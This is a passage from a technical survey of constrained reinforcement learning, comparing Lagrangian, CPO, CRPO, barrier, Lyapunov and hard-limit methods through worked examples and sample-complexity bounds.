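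R* is unknown in advance, but if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no expected return exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so λ* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 for a slack of ξ = 1 and 10,000 for ξ = 0.01.

Ding and colleagues cap the multiplier at twice this bound. Exceeding the limit by one unit can raise the reward by at most λ*, so a penalty of at least 2λ* per unit makes every violation a net loss. A policy with a small total loss must therefore have a small violation.

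When no policy has any slack, the set of optimal multipliers may be unbounded. If the limit in the running example is 0, then D(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0), so every λ ≥ 1 is optimal.

### Dual descent

The most direct way to use the theorem is to minimise D step by step. Paternain and colleagues analyse this procedure:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train a policy as fully as possible on the reward r − λc.
3. Measure its cost C(π) and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.
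4. Return to step 2.

The third step moves λ downhill on D, because the slope of D is d − C(π), where π is the policy that maximises the Lagrangian. In the running example with η = 0.5, λ takes the values 0, 0.35, 0.70, 1.05, 0.90, 1.25, 1.10 and 0.95. The agent always takes the risky action when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1, so it never uses the best policy, p = 0.3, in these rounds.

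Averaged over rounds, the cost exceeds the limit by much less. Each round raises λ by at least η times the excess cost, or lowers it by at most η times the unused allowance, so the average excess after n rounds is at most λ/(ηn). This bound shrinks to zero as n grows if λ stays bounded.

Paternain and colleagues prove that D(λ) gets within ε of its minimum in at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηε) rounds, where λ₀ is the starting value, apart from a further error that grows with the step size and the training error in step 2. They assume that the training error stays below a fixed bound for every λ. Ding and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming access to a solver for a non-convex problem. This objection is serious for neural networks, since training may stop at a poor policy for some values of λ.

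Paternain and colleagues also tested the method on a small grid where the shortest route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved step 2 exactly with a shortest-path algorithm. It shrank more slowly when they replaced full training with a single gradient step, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

### Updating the policy and multiplier together

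Training a new policy for every λ takes a lot of computation, so primal-dual methods usually alternate between one small improvement to the policy and one small change to λ. In 2020, Ding and colleagues introduced a version called NPG-PD, which improves the policy with natural policy gradient steps. These steps measure distance by how much the action probabilities change, not by how much the parameters change.

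If the policy is a table, the update has a simple form. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in state s, using the reward r − λc. Each round makes two changes:

- It multiplies π(a | s) by exp(η₁A(s, a)/(1 − γ)), then rescales the probabilities in each state to add up to 1.
- It adds η₂(C(π) − d) to λ, then clips the result to between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ξ).

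Suppose the agent in the running example starts with p = 0.5 and λ = 0. The step size in Ding and colleagues' theorem is η₁ = 2 ln 2 for two actions. The risky action's advantage is 1 higher than the safe action's, so the update multiplies its odds by e^(2 ln 2) = 4 and raises p from 0.5 to 0.8. In the same round, λ rises by 0.2η₂, which starts making the risky action less attractive.

Ding and colleagues prove that after T rounds with exact gradients, the average reward is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T) below the best feasible reward, and the average cost exceeds the limit by at most (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T). Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, which is a strong result for a non-convex problem. But the constants are large enough that with γ = 0.9, it takes 49 million rounds to guarantee an average reward shortfall of at most 0.1. An agent that estimates its gradients from experience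 needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes to reach an accuracy of ε.

Ding and colleagues' guarantee is weaker for the ordinary policy gradient than for the natural gradient. They prove only that the errors shrink as 1/T^(1/4), with a bound that grows with the number of states and actions. They also assume that the starting policy earns at least as much reward as the best feasible one.

### PPO-Lagrangian in practice

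Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for research on safe exploration. One widely used method of this kind is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. OmniSafe's code repeats these steps:

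1. Run the current policy and record the mean total cost per episode.
2. Add η times the excess over the limit to λ, and set λ to 0 if the result is negative.
3. Estimate a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C for the recorded actions, using two learned value functions.
4. Improve the policy using the combined advantage (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ), and update the value functions.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as the penalty rises, without changing which action looks best. At λ = 9, for example, the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9.

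The settings for λ have a large effect. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of another library, SafePO, gives an example with a cost limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. If the mean episode cost is 50, the rule in step 2 raises λ to 0.876 in a single update. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, the first update would raise λ by about 0.035, however far the cost was above the limit.

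OmniSafe's developers write that the Lagrangian method "turns unsafe algorithm to a safe one", but they also list overshoot among its problems. They warn that a large starting value or learning rate for λ can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations. The theory supports these warnings better than the claim of safety, because PPO-Lagrangian does not train to convergence for each λ, cap λ using a known slack or return an average of its policies.

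Steps 2 and 3 also use different measures of cost, and the software does not warn about this. Step 2 uses the undiscounted total cost of an episode, while the cost advantage in step 3 is discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts in full when the code adjusts λ but at only 37% of its value when the code adjusts the policy. The two updates therefore do not belong to the same Lagrangian, and the zero-gap theorem does not cover their combination.

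### The price of zero violation

Theorists distinguish two targets for a learned policy. Relaxed feasibility requires a reward within ε of the best and allows the expected cost to exceed the limit by up to ε. Strict feasibility requires the same reward but does not allow the expected cost to exceed the limit.

An algorithm can achieve strict feasibility by aiming for a slightly lower limit than the real one. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, used this idea to reduce the number of samples from the order of 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, ignoring other factors, that is 100 samples instead of 100,000.

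Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out what strict feasibility costs when the learner has a simulator that returns samples for any state and action. With S states, A actions and ζ as the largest slack of any policy, the number of samples is, up to logarithms:

| Target | Samples |
|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
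| Strict feasibility | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |

The relaxed rate is the same as for an MDP with no cost limit. Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the strict rate, so no algorithm can remove the extra factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). With γ = 0.9, where the total cost is between 0 and 10, strict feasibility takes about 4 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility when the slack ζ is 5, 100 times as many when it is 1, and 10,000 times as many when it is 0.1.

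This factor comes from the multiplier λ*. To allow for errors in its cost estimates, the learner lowers the cost limit by some amount Δ, which reduces the reward by up to about λ*Δ. Since λ* can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)ζ), keeping this loss below ε requires a Δ of about ε(1 − γ)ζ. The learner must therefore estimate costs to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ rather than ε. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this accuracy requires more samples by a factor of about 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

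Under relaxed feasibility, the learner can instead raise the limit slightly. This creates slack of order ε even if the original problem has almost none, so the bound no longer depends on ζ.

Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm runs dual descent on an estimated model and returns a mixture of the resulting policies. It uses few samples but may need a lot of computation. For relaxed feasibility with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm runs for around 100 million rounds in the theorem, up to constants, and solves an entire MDP in each round.

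Later results suggest that strict feasibility also requires more samples in other settings. Liu and colleagues obtained the corresponding rates in 2026 for an agent that learns from whole episodes without a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same 1/ζ² factor in its bound for long-run averages. For problems with several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines a policy's slack as its smallest slack on any of them, so a single tight limit can make the whole problem require many samples.

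### When the agent cannot see the full state

All these results assume that the agent observes the state. A robot with a noisy camera does not, and its best action may depend on everything it has seen. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) extend primal-dual methods to this case in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. They treat a window of recent observations and actions as the state.

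Shortening the history changes the estimated costs, so a policy that meets the limit in the window model may break it in reality. To control the error, Zaccaria and colleagues assume that the influence of the past on the agent's beliefs about the current state shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − κ with every new action and observation. With a window of l past steps, the error in expected reward or cost is then at most

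δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ)².

Every policy that is feasible in the window model is also feasible in reality if the algorithm uses the limit d − δ(l) in the model. With the original limit d, a policy that appears feasible may exceed that limit in reality by up to δ(l).

Lowering the limit uses up slack, so the original problem must have a slack of more than 2δ(l), or the window model may have no strictly feasible policy. For γ = 0.9, κ = 0.5 and a slack of 1, this requires a window of nine steps. With five possible observations and four actions, there are about 2.6 trillion such windows, which makes a table impractical. These are worst-case figures. In Zaccaria and colleagues' experiments on a 7 by 7 grid, longer windows reduced both the reward shortfall and the constraint violation. Their guarantee covers averages over all rounds, and they note that it does not ensure that each round's policy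 is feasible or that the final round's policy performs well.

### Equal values do not give a feasible policy

Suppose dual descent finds λ = 1 exactly in the running example, and the training algorithm then returns "always risky". This policy maximizes the Lagrangian, which is the training objective, with a value of 1 − (1 − 0.3) = 0.3. However, its expected cost is 1, more than three times the limit.

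The same thing can happen in any finite problem whose best feasible policy has to randomise. With λ fixed at λ*, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy that is deterministic. A training algorithm that always returns a deterministic policy will never solve the constrained problem, even with the right multiplier and unlimited training. Paternain and colleagues point out that the constrained and penalised problems trace out the same trade-offs between reward and cost, but this equivalence holds only for the values, not for the policies that a fixed λ selects.

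Their convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it bounds the dual function and not the reward or cost of any particular policy. Vaswani and colleagues point out this difference and bound the reward and the constraint violation separately, but only for the mixture policy, not the last iterate.

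## Methods that try to keep every policy update within the limit

A Lagrangian method offers no safety guarantee for the policies it runs while its multiplier is still settling. Those policies matter as much as the final one on an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or hurt someone nearby. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) therefore made each policy update a small constrained problem. If the starting policy is feasible and every update keeps the cost within the limit, the agent is safe both during and after training. CPO also works with neural networks, whereas OptPess-LP and similar algorithms need a table of states.

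### How CPO updates a policy

Ideally, each update would pick the nearby policy with the highest reward among those that meet the limit. But the agent's data come from the current policy, and the cost of a new policy depends on which states the new policy visits. An exact formula links the current policy π to a new policy π′:

C(π′) = C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra cost that action a leads to in state s, compared with π's average choice there. The expectation is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. CPO replaces this formula with a surrogate that takes the states from π and the actions from π′. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, notes that such a surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true quantity at the current policy. The surrogate is therefore accurate for small changes to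 the policy.

The surrogate can be wrong for larger policy changes. The earlier robot enters a corridor with probability p and speeds there with probability q. If speeding has a cost of 1 and both probabilities are 0.5, the expected cost is 0.25 (ignoring discounting). If an update raises both probabilities to 0.55, the surrogate adds 0.025 for each change and predicts a cost of 0.30. The true cost is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The surrogate omits the product of the two changes because it weights the change in speeding by the old probability of entering the corridor. With a limit of 0.3, the update therefore satisfies the surrogate constraint but violates the true one.

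CPO therefore also limits how far the policy can move. It measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the current policy's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and requires this divergence to average at most δ over the states that the current policy visits. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region. With δ = 0.01, the probability of any given action changes by at most about 7 percentage points on average across those states.

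Each update has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost and its reward and cost advantages.
2. Compute the gradients g and b of the reward and cost surrogates with respect to the policy's parameters, and a matrix H that describes how fast the KL divergence grows as the parameters change.
3. Find the parameter change x that maximises gᵀx subject to C(π) − d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.
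4. If no x meets both conditions, take a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows.
5. Shorten the step, if necessary, until the sampled estimates meet the conditions on cost and KL divergence.

Step 3 replaces the cost surrogate with a straight line and the KL divergence with a quadratic. The resulting problem is convex, and with one cost limit it has a closed-form solution. When the trust region restricts the step, the solution is

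x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / τ,

where λ and τ are the multipliers of the cost limit and the trust region. The recovery step is x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b. CPO computes λ from scratch in every update, so λ does not have to build up over many rounds before the cost falls.

In the running example, the only parameter is the probability p of the risky action. Starting from p = 0.2 with δ = 0.01, the first update raises p to 0.257, and the second raises it to 0.3, where it stays. Starting from p = 0.5, a single update cannot lower p enough to meet the limit, so two recovery steps lower it to 0.429 and then 0.359 before a third update reaches 0.3. The last iterate is therefore the best feasible policy, whereas dual descent on the same problem ran only p = 0 or p = 1. The surrogate is exact here because the agent makes only one decision.

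### A true bound that says little

For longer problems, Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the surrogate problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because a changed action can affect which states the agent visits for the rest of the episode, and the other arises because the resulting extra cost adds up over the episode.

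With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the violation is 0.1414 × 0.99 × ε / 0.0001, or about 1,400ε. If the new policy in some state moves 7 percentage points of probability from one action to another that leads to 10 more units of total cost, then ε is at least 0.7 and the bound is at least 980. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible violation.

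The following table shows how quickly this gets worse as γ approaches 1, for δ = 0.01 and costs of at most 1 per step:

| γ | Bound on the violation | Highest possible total cost | Bound is uninformative if ε is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13ε | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1,400ε | 100 | 0.07 |
| 0.995 | 5,600ε | 200 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 141,000ε | 1,000 | 0.007 |

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, with cost limits from 0.1 to 10. With these values of γ and δ and a limit of 10, the theorem guarantees a cost below twice the limit only if ε is below about 0.002.

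The bound is so loose because it assumes every change in the policy pushes the agent towards the worst state. Typical errors are much smaller but can still matter. Suppose a robot reaches a hazard only if it chooses the same direction 50 times in a row. Raising the probability of that choice from 0.90 to 0.93 stays within the trust region. The surrogate predicts the chance of reaching the hazard will rise from 0.5% to 1.4%, but it actually rises to 2.7%.

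Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps every policy feasible by including the surrogate's possible error in the constraint. They chose the trust region instead because this update could take very small steps when γ is close to 1.

### Where CPO's code departs from its theorem

The theorem assumes exact quantities and an exact solution of the surrogate problem. The code departs from these assumptions in several places:

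- **Sampled advantages.** The code estimates advantages from a finite batch of episodes, using learned value functions. With one setting of the estimator, Achiam and colleagues found that it greatly overestimated the cost gradient for the more complex robots, which led to unsafe steps.
- **Linearisation.** The straight line and the quadratic add their own errors to the surrogate's. H is also too large to invert for a neural network, so the code only approximates the products that involve its inverse.
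- **Line search.** Step 5 checks the surrogate on sampled data, not the true cost of the new policy. It would accept the corridor policy with a true cost of 0.3025.
- **Recovery.** After a violation, the surrogate problem may have no solution. The bound does not cover the recovery steps that follow.

Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin for these reasons. In most of their experiments, they increased the cost by a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. This almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors, but the margin's reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

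In the abstract of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), the guarantee is "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but in the related work section it becomes constraint satisfaction throughout training. Other researchers later repeated the stronger claim. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, are more careful and point out that the guarantee relies on exact gradients.

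*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) tries to remove the violations by building the cost limit into the shape of the trust region. An exact update from a safe policy would then never break the limit. But computing that trust region requires the new policy's cost, which is unknown until the policy is run. The practical algorithm, C-TRPO, therefore still relies on a surrogate and a recovery step.

### Switching between reward and cost

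*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses a simpler rule. In every round, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is at most the limit d plus a small tolerance η, it takes one step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it takes one step to lower the cost. The algorithm needs reliable cost estimates, but it does not need a feasible starting policy or a multiplier. Because the rule does not rely on strong duality, researchers have also adapted it to robust constrained MDPs.

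Suppose that in the running example each step multiplies or divides the odds of the risky action by 1.65, and that η = 0.02. The first step takes p from 0.2 to 0.29. This is within the limit, so the next step raises the reward and takes p to 0.40. The algorithm then lowers the cost, which returns p to 0.29, and keeps alternating between these two values. Half the policies the agent runs therefore have an expected cost of 0.40. Smaller steps would reduce the overshoot.

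This is consistent with CRPO's theorem, which applies only to a policy drawn at random from the rounds whose estimated cost was within the tolerance. In the example, that policy has p = 0.2 or p = 0.29, both of which are feasible. An engineer who instead deploys the last iterate may get p = 0.40.

For a table with S states and A actions, the drawn policy's reward shortfall and constraint violation are both of order √(SA) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T) after T rounds. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 4 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Each round also includes many steps of value learning.

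For neural networks, the theorem adds an error term that shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving the error term requires a network 256 times as wide. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, but Xu and colleagues' experiments used two hidden layers of 128 units each.

The main practical risk is an error in the cost critic, the network trained to estimate the cost. If the critic underestimates the cost by 0.1, the algorithm keeps raising the reward until the true cost is about 0.1 above the limit, and it records those policies as feasible.

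Xu and colleagues report that CRPO performed well over a wide range of tolerances on two control tasks. However, in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022) found that changing CRPO's settings greatly changed its reward and violations on a small grid task. They were promoting a rival algorithm, but sampling noise cannot explain the variation because they gave CRPO the true model in this test.

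### Approaching the limit from inside

For each cost limit d, interior-point methods add the term log(d − C(π))/t to the objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the policy's cost C(π) approaches d, which creates a barrier at the limit. A larger t lets the policy get closer to the limit. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds this barrier to PPO's objective.

In the running example, the objective is p + log(0.3 − p)/t, which is highest at p = 0.3 − 1/t. With t = 20, the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.25 and gives up 0.05 of reward. This matches the theorem in *IPO*, which bounds the loss by m/t for m limits.

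The theorem covers only the best solution of the barrier problem, not the intermediate policies. IPO uses a fixed learning rate, so a step can cross the barrier. At p = 0.2 and t = 20, the gradient is 0.5, and a learning rate of 0.3 takes p to 0.35, where the logarithm is undefined. The proof also assumes that a policy with a zero gradient is the best one for the Lagrangian. That holds for convex problems but can fail for a neural network.

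Ni and Kamgarpour prove that every policy stays feasible with high probability if the algorithm chooses its step sizes more carefully. The algorithm starts from a known policy that satisfies the constraints with some slack. Before each step, it cautiously estimates the remaining slack and how quickly the step would use it up, then picks a step too short to exhaust it. This guarantee is much stronger than those for CPO and CRPO because it covers every iterate, including the last.

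This takes an enormous amount of data. Near the limit, halving the slack multiplies the number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient by 16. With one cost limit, the number of episodes per update also grows as 1/(1 − γ)¹⁴, and for γ = 0.9 that factor alone is 10¹⁴. The proof also assumes that any policy close to the limit can regain slack at some minimum rate, which is hard to check for a neural network.

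In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid experiment, IPO also stayed within the limit, but only after they tuned its step size by hand. The theorem does not cover an implementation with a hand-tuned step size or ordinary batch sizes, even if its runs look just as safe.

### Separate limits for each state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the limit on total cost into a separate limit for each state. They use a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. In this case the function L(s) is an allowance for all the cost from state s onwards, and the allowance of the starting state is at most d. In every state, the policy must satisfy

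expected immediate cost + expected allowance of the next state ≤ L(s).

This condition is linear in the action probabilities of state s and does not involve those of any other state. If it holds in every state, the expected total cost is at most L(start), and therefore at most d.

The method needs a feasible baseline policy. One way to construct L is to take the baseline's expected cost from each state and spread the unused part of the limit evenly over the expected number of steps. In the corridor example, the baseline has p = q = 0.5, a cost of 0.25 and an average of 1.5 decisions per episode. With a limit of 0.3, each decision gets an extra 0.05/1.5 = 0.033. The allowance is then 0.533 in the corridor and 0.3 at the start. The robot may speed with probability up to 0.533 and enter with probability up to 0.3/0.533 = 0.5625. The highest possible cost is 0.5625 × 0.533 = 0.3, so this update,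 unlike the CPO update, cannot break the limit.

The new policy becomes the next baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that if the calculations are exact, every policy in this sequence is feasible and none performs worse than the one before.

However, separate limits can trap the agent at a poor policy. Suppose entering the corridor earns 1 and speeding there earns another 0.1. After one update, the robot has no slack left. It cannot enter more often unless it first slows down, but slowing down alone would reduce its reward. It therefore stays at a reward of 0.59, although it could earn 1.03 by always entering and speeding 30% of the time. CPO could make this trade because its constraint adds up the changes in all states. Chow and colleagues prove that their approach can find an optimal policy, but only if the baseline is already close enough to optimal.

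For large problems, neural networks estimate the expected costs and the number of remaining steps. The algorithm solves the local programs on a sample of states and trains a policy network to imitate the solutions. The guarantee no longer holds, because the network may not match the solutions that satisfy the local limits. If the network enters the corridor with probability 0.58 and speeds with probability 0.55, the cost is 0.319, even though every local program was feasible.

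On a 25 by 25 grid, Chow and colleagues found that once training had found a safe policy, later policies stayed safe. But these runs started from a random policy, although the theorem requires a feasible baseline. The follow-up paper, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, aims only for "near-safe" policies.

### The case for approximate control

The developers of these methods know that the approximations can fail. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), which extends CPO to several agents, acknowledges that an update may produce an infeasible policy, but argues that the algorithm can easily recover because each update is small.

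The mathematics partly supports this. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) explains that the error from linearising a smooth constraint shrinks with the square of the step size, while the intended change in cost shrinks only in proportion to the step size. If the corridor update raised both probabilities by 0.025 instead of 0.05, the surrogate's error would fall from 0.0025 to about 0.0006. A CPO update also predicts the new policy's cost before the agent runs it, while a standard Lagrangian method raises its multiplier only after observing a violation.

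This is a good reason to prefer approximate control to none, particularly in simulation or on equipment that tolerates brief violations. The reason is weaker when a single violation can do lasting damage. Recovery also depends on the same cost estimates as the original update, so the recovery step may never start if those estimates are too low.

CPO's calculations with H require a lot of computation, and Belouadah and colleagues cite experiments in which simpler methods did as well or better, though how closely trained agents keep to their limits is a separate empirical question. Their own algorithm, CSPO, keeps the Lagrange multiplier and adds an immediate correction whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit. The correction uses how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters, but not H. It speeds up recovery but, unlike the barrier method with adaptive steps, does not guarantee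 that the agent stays within the limit during training.

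## Hard limits on each episode and their computational cost

Linear programs, Lagrangian methods and constrained policy updates mostly limit the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. This is true even of Ni and Kamgarpour's barrier method, which keeps every policy feasible. In the running example, the best feasible policy exceeds the limit in three out of ten episodes.

Some researchers therefore think that expected cost is the wrong quantity to limit. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) notes that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where succeeding 99% of the time may not be enough. It also shows that an average can hide large differences between starting positions. On a simulated double pendulum, a Lagrangian method and CPO both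 met the limit on average, but they favoured the task over safety from some starting positions and safety over the task from others.

### Limits that hold in every episode

An almost-sure limit requires the total cost of an episode to be at most d with probability 1. An anytime limit requires the same of the running total at every step. The two are equivalent if costs are never negative, but they can differ if some are, as when a car's cost is the fuel it uses minus the fuel it adds. If the car has a 40-litre tank and needs 45 litres to reach a filling station, where it would add 20, its total of 25 litres is within a limit of 40, but it runs out of fuel on the way. A chance constraint lets the total exceed d with probability at most δ.

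In the running example, an almost-sure or anytime limit of 0.3 permits only the safe action. In longer problems, a hard limit need not reduce the reward, as long as the agent keeps track of the cost it has already incurred. McMahan and Zhu prove this with a two-step problem. In the version with a limit of 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, or do nothing.

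| Policy | Expected reward | Highest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never takes the reward | 0 | 1 |
| Takes it half the time, ignoring the first cost | 0.5 | 2 |
| Takes it only if the first step cost 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second policy meets a limit of 1 on expected cost, but its cost is 2 in a quarter of episodes. The third policy earns as much reward, and its cost never exceeds 1. A policy without memory can stay within the limit in every episode only by giving up all reward.

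Hard limits also suit people who want a deterministic policy, because randomising never helps under an anytime limit. Any feasible randomised policy can be replaced with a deterministic one that always takes the best of the actions the randomised policy might have picked. Every resulting episode could also have occurred under the randomised policy, so none breaks the limit. The running example shows that this argument fails for limits on expected cost.

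### Adding the remaining allowance to the state

Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") gives the agent this memory. Other methods add a Lagrange multiplier or a quantity related to CVaR to the state, but Sauté RL adds the remaining allowance z:

1. Set z to the cost limit d at the start of each episode.
2. Let the policy observe z along with the state.
3. After a step with cost c, replace z with (z − c)/γ, where γ is the discount factor for costs. The division reflects the fact that the same allowance covers more cost later, when costs count for less.
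4. Pay the normal reward while z is at least 0. Once z is negative, pay −n at every step instead.
5. Train the agent with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

With an infinite penalty n, a policy that ever breaks the limit has an infinitely bad expected return. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy under this penalty has a finite expected return, it is also the best policy under the almost-sure limit. They also prove that as n grows, the best achievable expected return converges to its value under an infinite penalty.

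Code needs a finite n, however, and the optimal policy may then risk the penalty if the extra reward is large enough. Suppose the last action of an episode earns an extra reward of 1 but has a 0.4% chance of using up the allowance, which would trigger one penalty of 200. The expected penalty is 0.8, so the optimal policy takes the action. The policy therefore no longer stays within the limit almost surely, and nothing in the training output shows this. Sootla and colleagues used n = 200 for the double pendulum. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again. They attribute this to numerical problems, since the normal costs of the task were between 0 and 1.

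The method still worked well in their tests. On a pendulum task, they trained three algorithms with the added allowance, five times each, and ran 100 test episodes per trained policy. No episode exceeded the limit, whereas some did with the Lagrangian methods and CPO. (With 500 violation-free episodes per algorithm, we can be 95% confident only that each algorithm's average violation rate is below about 0.6%.) On a harder navigation task, where the robot observes dozens of sensor readings, a few episodes exceeded the limit.

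When Sootla and colleagues hid z from the policy on the double pendulum, the agent left part of its allowance unused and did much worse at the task. Showing z to the policy also allowed a single policy, trained with random limits between 5 and 100, to follow different limits by starting from a different z. Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues did not study problems with several limits.

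### Why exact planning is hard

If the agent knows the transition probabilities and costs, it needs no penalty. McMahan and Zhu's planner tracks the running total of costs and removes every action that could push the total over the limit. This leaves an ordinary MDP whose solution is exactly optimal. But the running total may take a huge number of values.

McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard by encoding the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Their encoding needs only one state and two actions. At step i, the agent either takes item i, earning its value as reward and incurring its weight as cost, or leaves it, with no reward or cost. A deterministic policy is then a choice of items, and since randomising never helps, the best policy solves the knapsack problem.

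Suppose the limit is 10 and the items have weights 6, 5 and 5 and values 7, 5 and 5. Under a hard limit, the best choice is the last two items, with a total value of 10. A limit on expected cost lets the agent in effect take fractions of items, which makes the problem easy to solve. The agent takes items in order of value per unit of weight until its expected cost reaches the limit. Here it always takes the first item and takes the second with probability 0.8. It earns 11 on average, but in 80% of episodes its cost is 11, which exceeds the limit.

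Knapsack problems with small whole-number weights are not hard in practice. In this example, the running total has at most 11 permitted values. But if the costs are arbitrary decimals, the number of possible totals can double with each step. McMahan and Zhu's exact planner took about a minute at 15 steps, where there can be 32,768 totals. At 50 steps there can be around 10¹⁵.

With two anytime limits, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. The proof uses the partition problem, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the agent adds the next number to either the first cost or the second, and each limit is half the sum of the list. For the numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, both limits are 5 and the final costs must add up to 10, so a policy is feasible only if it splits the list exactly. An algorithm guaranteed to find a feasible policy with any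 fraction of the best reward, however small, would therefore solve the partition problem. If the limits applied to expected costs, the agent could meet both by tossing a fair coin for each number.

Finding a feasible policy is NP-hard even with a single chance constraint on the total cost, as McMahan notes in a 2024 paper on deterministic policies.

### What rounding can save

Rounding costs reduces the number of possible running totals. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit. Every feasible policy remains feasible, so the planner's reward is at least as high as the best feasible reward under the true costs. But the planner's policy may exceed the limit. If the unit is 0.1, the limit is 1 and each step costs 0.19, the planner counts 0.1 per step and allows ten steps, for a true total of 1.9.

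The overrun is at most the number of steps times the unit, so users can make it as small as they like by choosing a finer unit. In McMahan and Zhu's tests on random knapsack problems, planning 100 steps took two seconds with an allowed overrun of 10%. Users who cannot accept any overrun can lower the limit in advance by the maximum overrun. This may greatly reduce the reward, since lowering a limit from 1 to 0.99 rules out an action with a cost of exactly 1.

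McMahan's 2024 algorithm avoids the overrun by rounding rewards instead of costs. It looks for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given reward. In each state, the agent picks an action and sets a reward target for every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average target meets the current target. The algorithm rounds these targets down. Lower targets are easier to meet, so the rounding never raises the policy's cost and introduces error only in the reward. The resulting deterministic policy stays within the limit and earns a reward within ε of the best.

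The algorithm handles a single limit, which can be expected, almost-sure or anytime. Its running time is polynomial, of order H⁷S⁵A/ε³ for H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of at most 1 per step. For ten steps, ten states, four actions and ε = 0.1, this is 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, ignoring constants. Judging by this bound, the result settles a theoretical question but does not yet provide a practical method.

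*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) allows a small violation when there are chance constraints or several limits at once. In each state, the agent chooses an action and assigns a cost budget to each possible next state. The immediate cost plus the average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget. Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method imposes the same condition but derives the budgets from a baseline policy instead of letting the agent choose them.

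To limit the number of cases, the algorithm adds up the average one next state at a time and rounds each partial sum up to a multiple of a unit ℓ. Rounding up never underestimates the average, but on its own it would reject some feasible choices. The algorithm therefore raises the threshold by ℓ(S + 1), which makes the violation possible.

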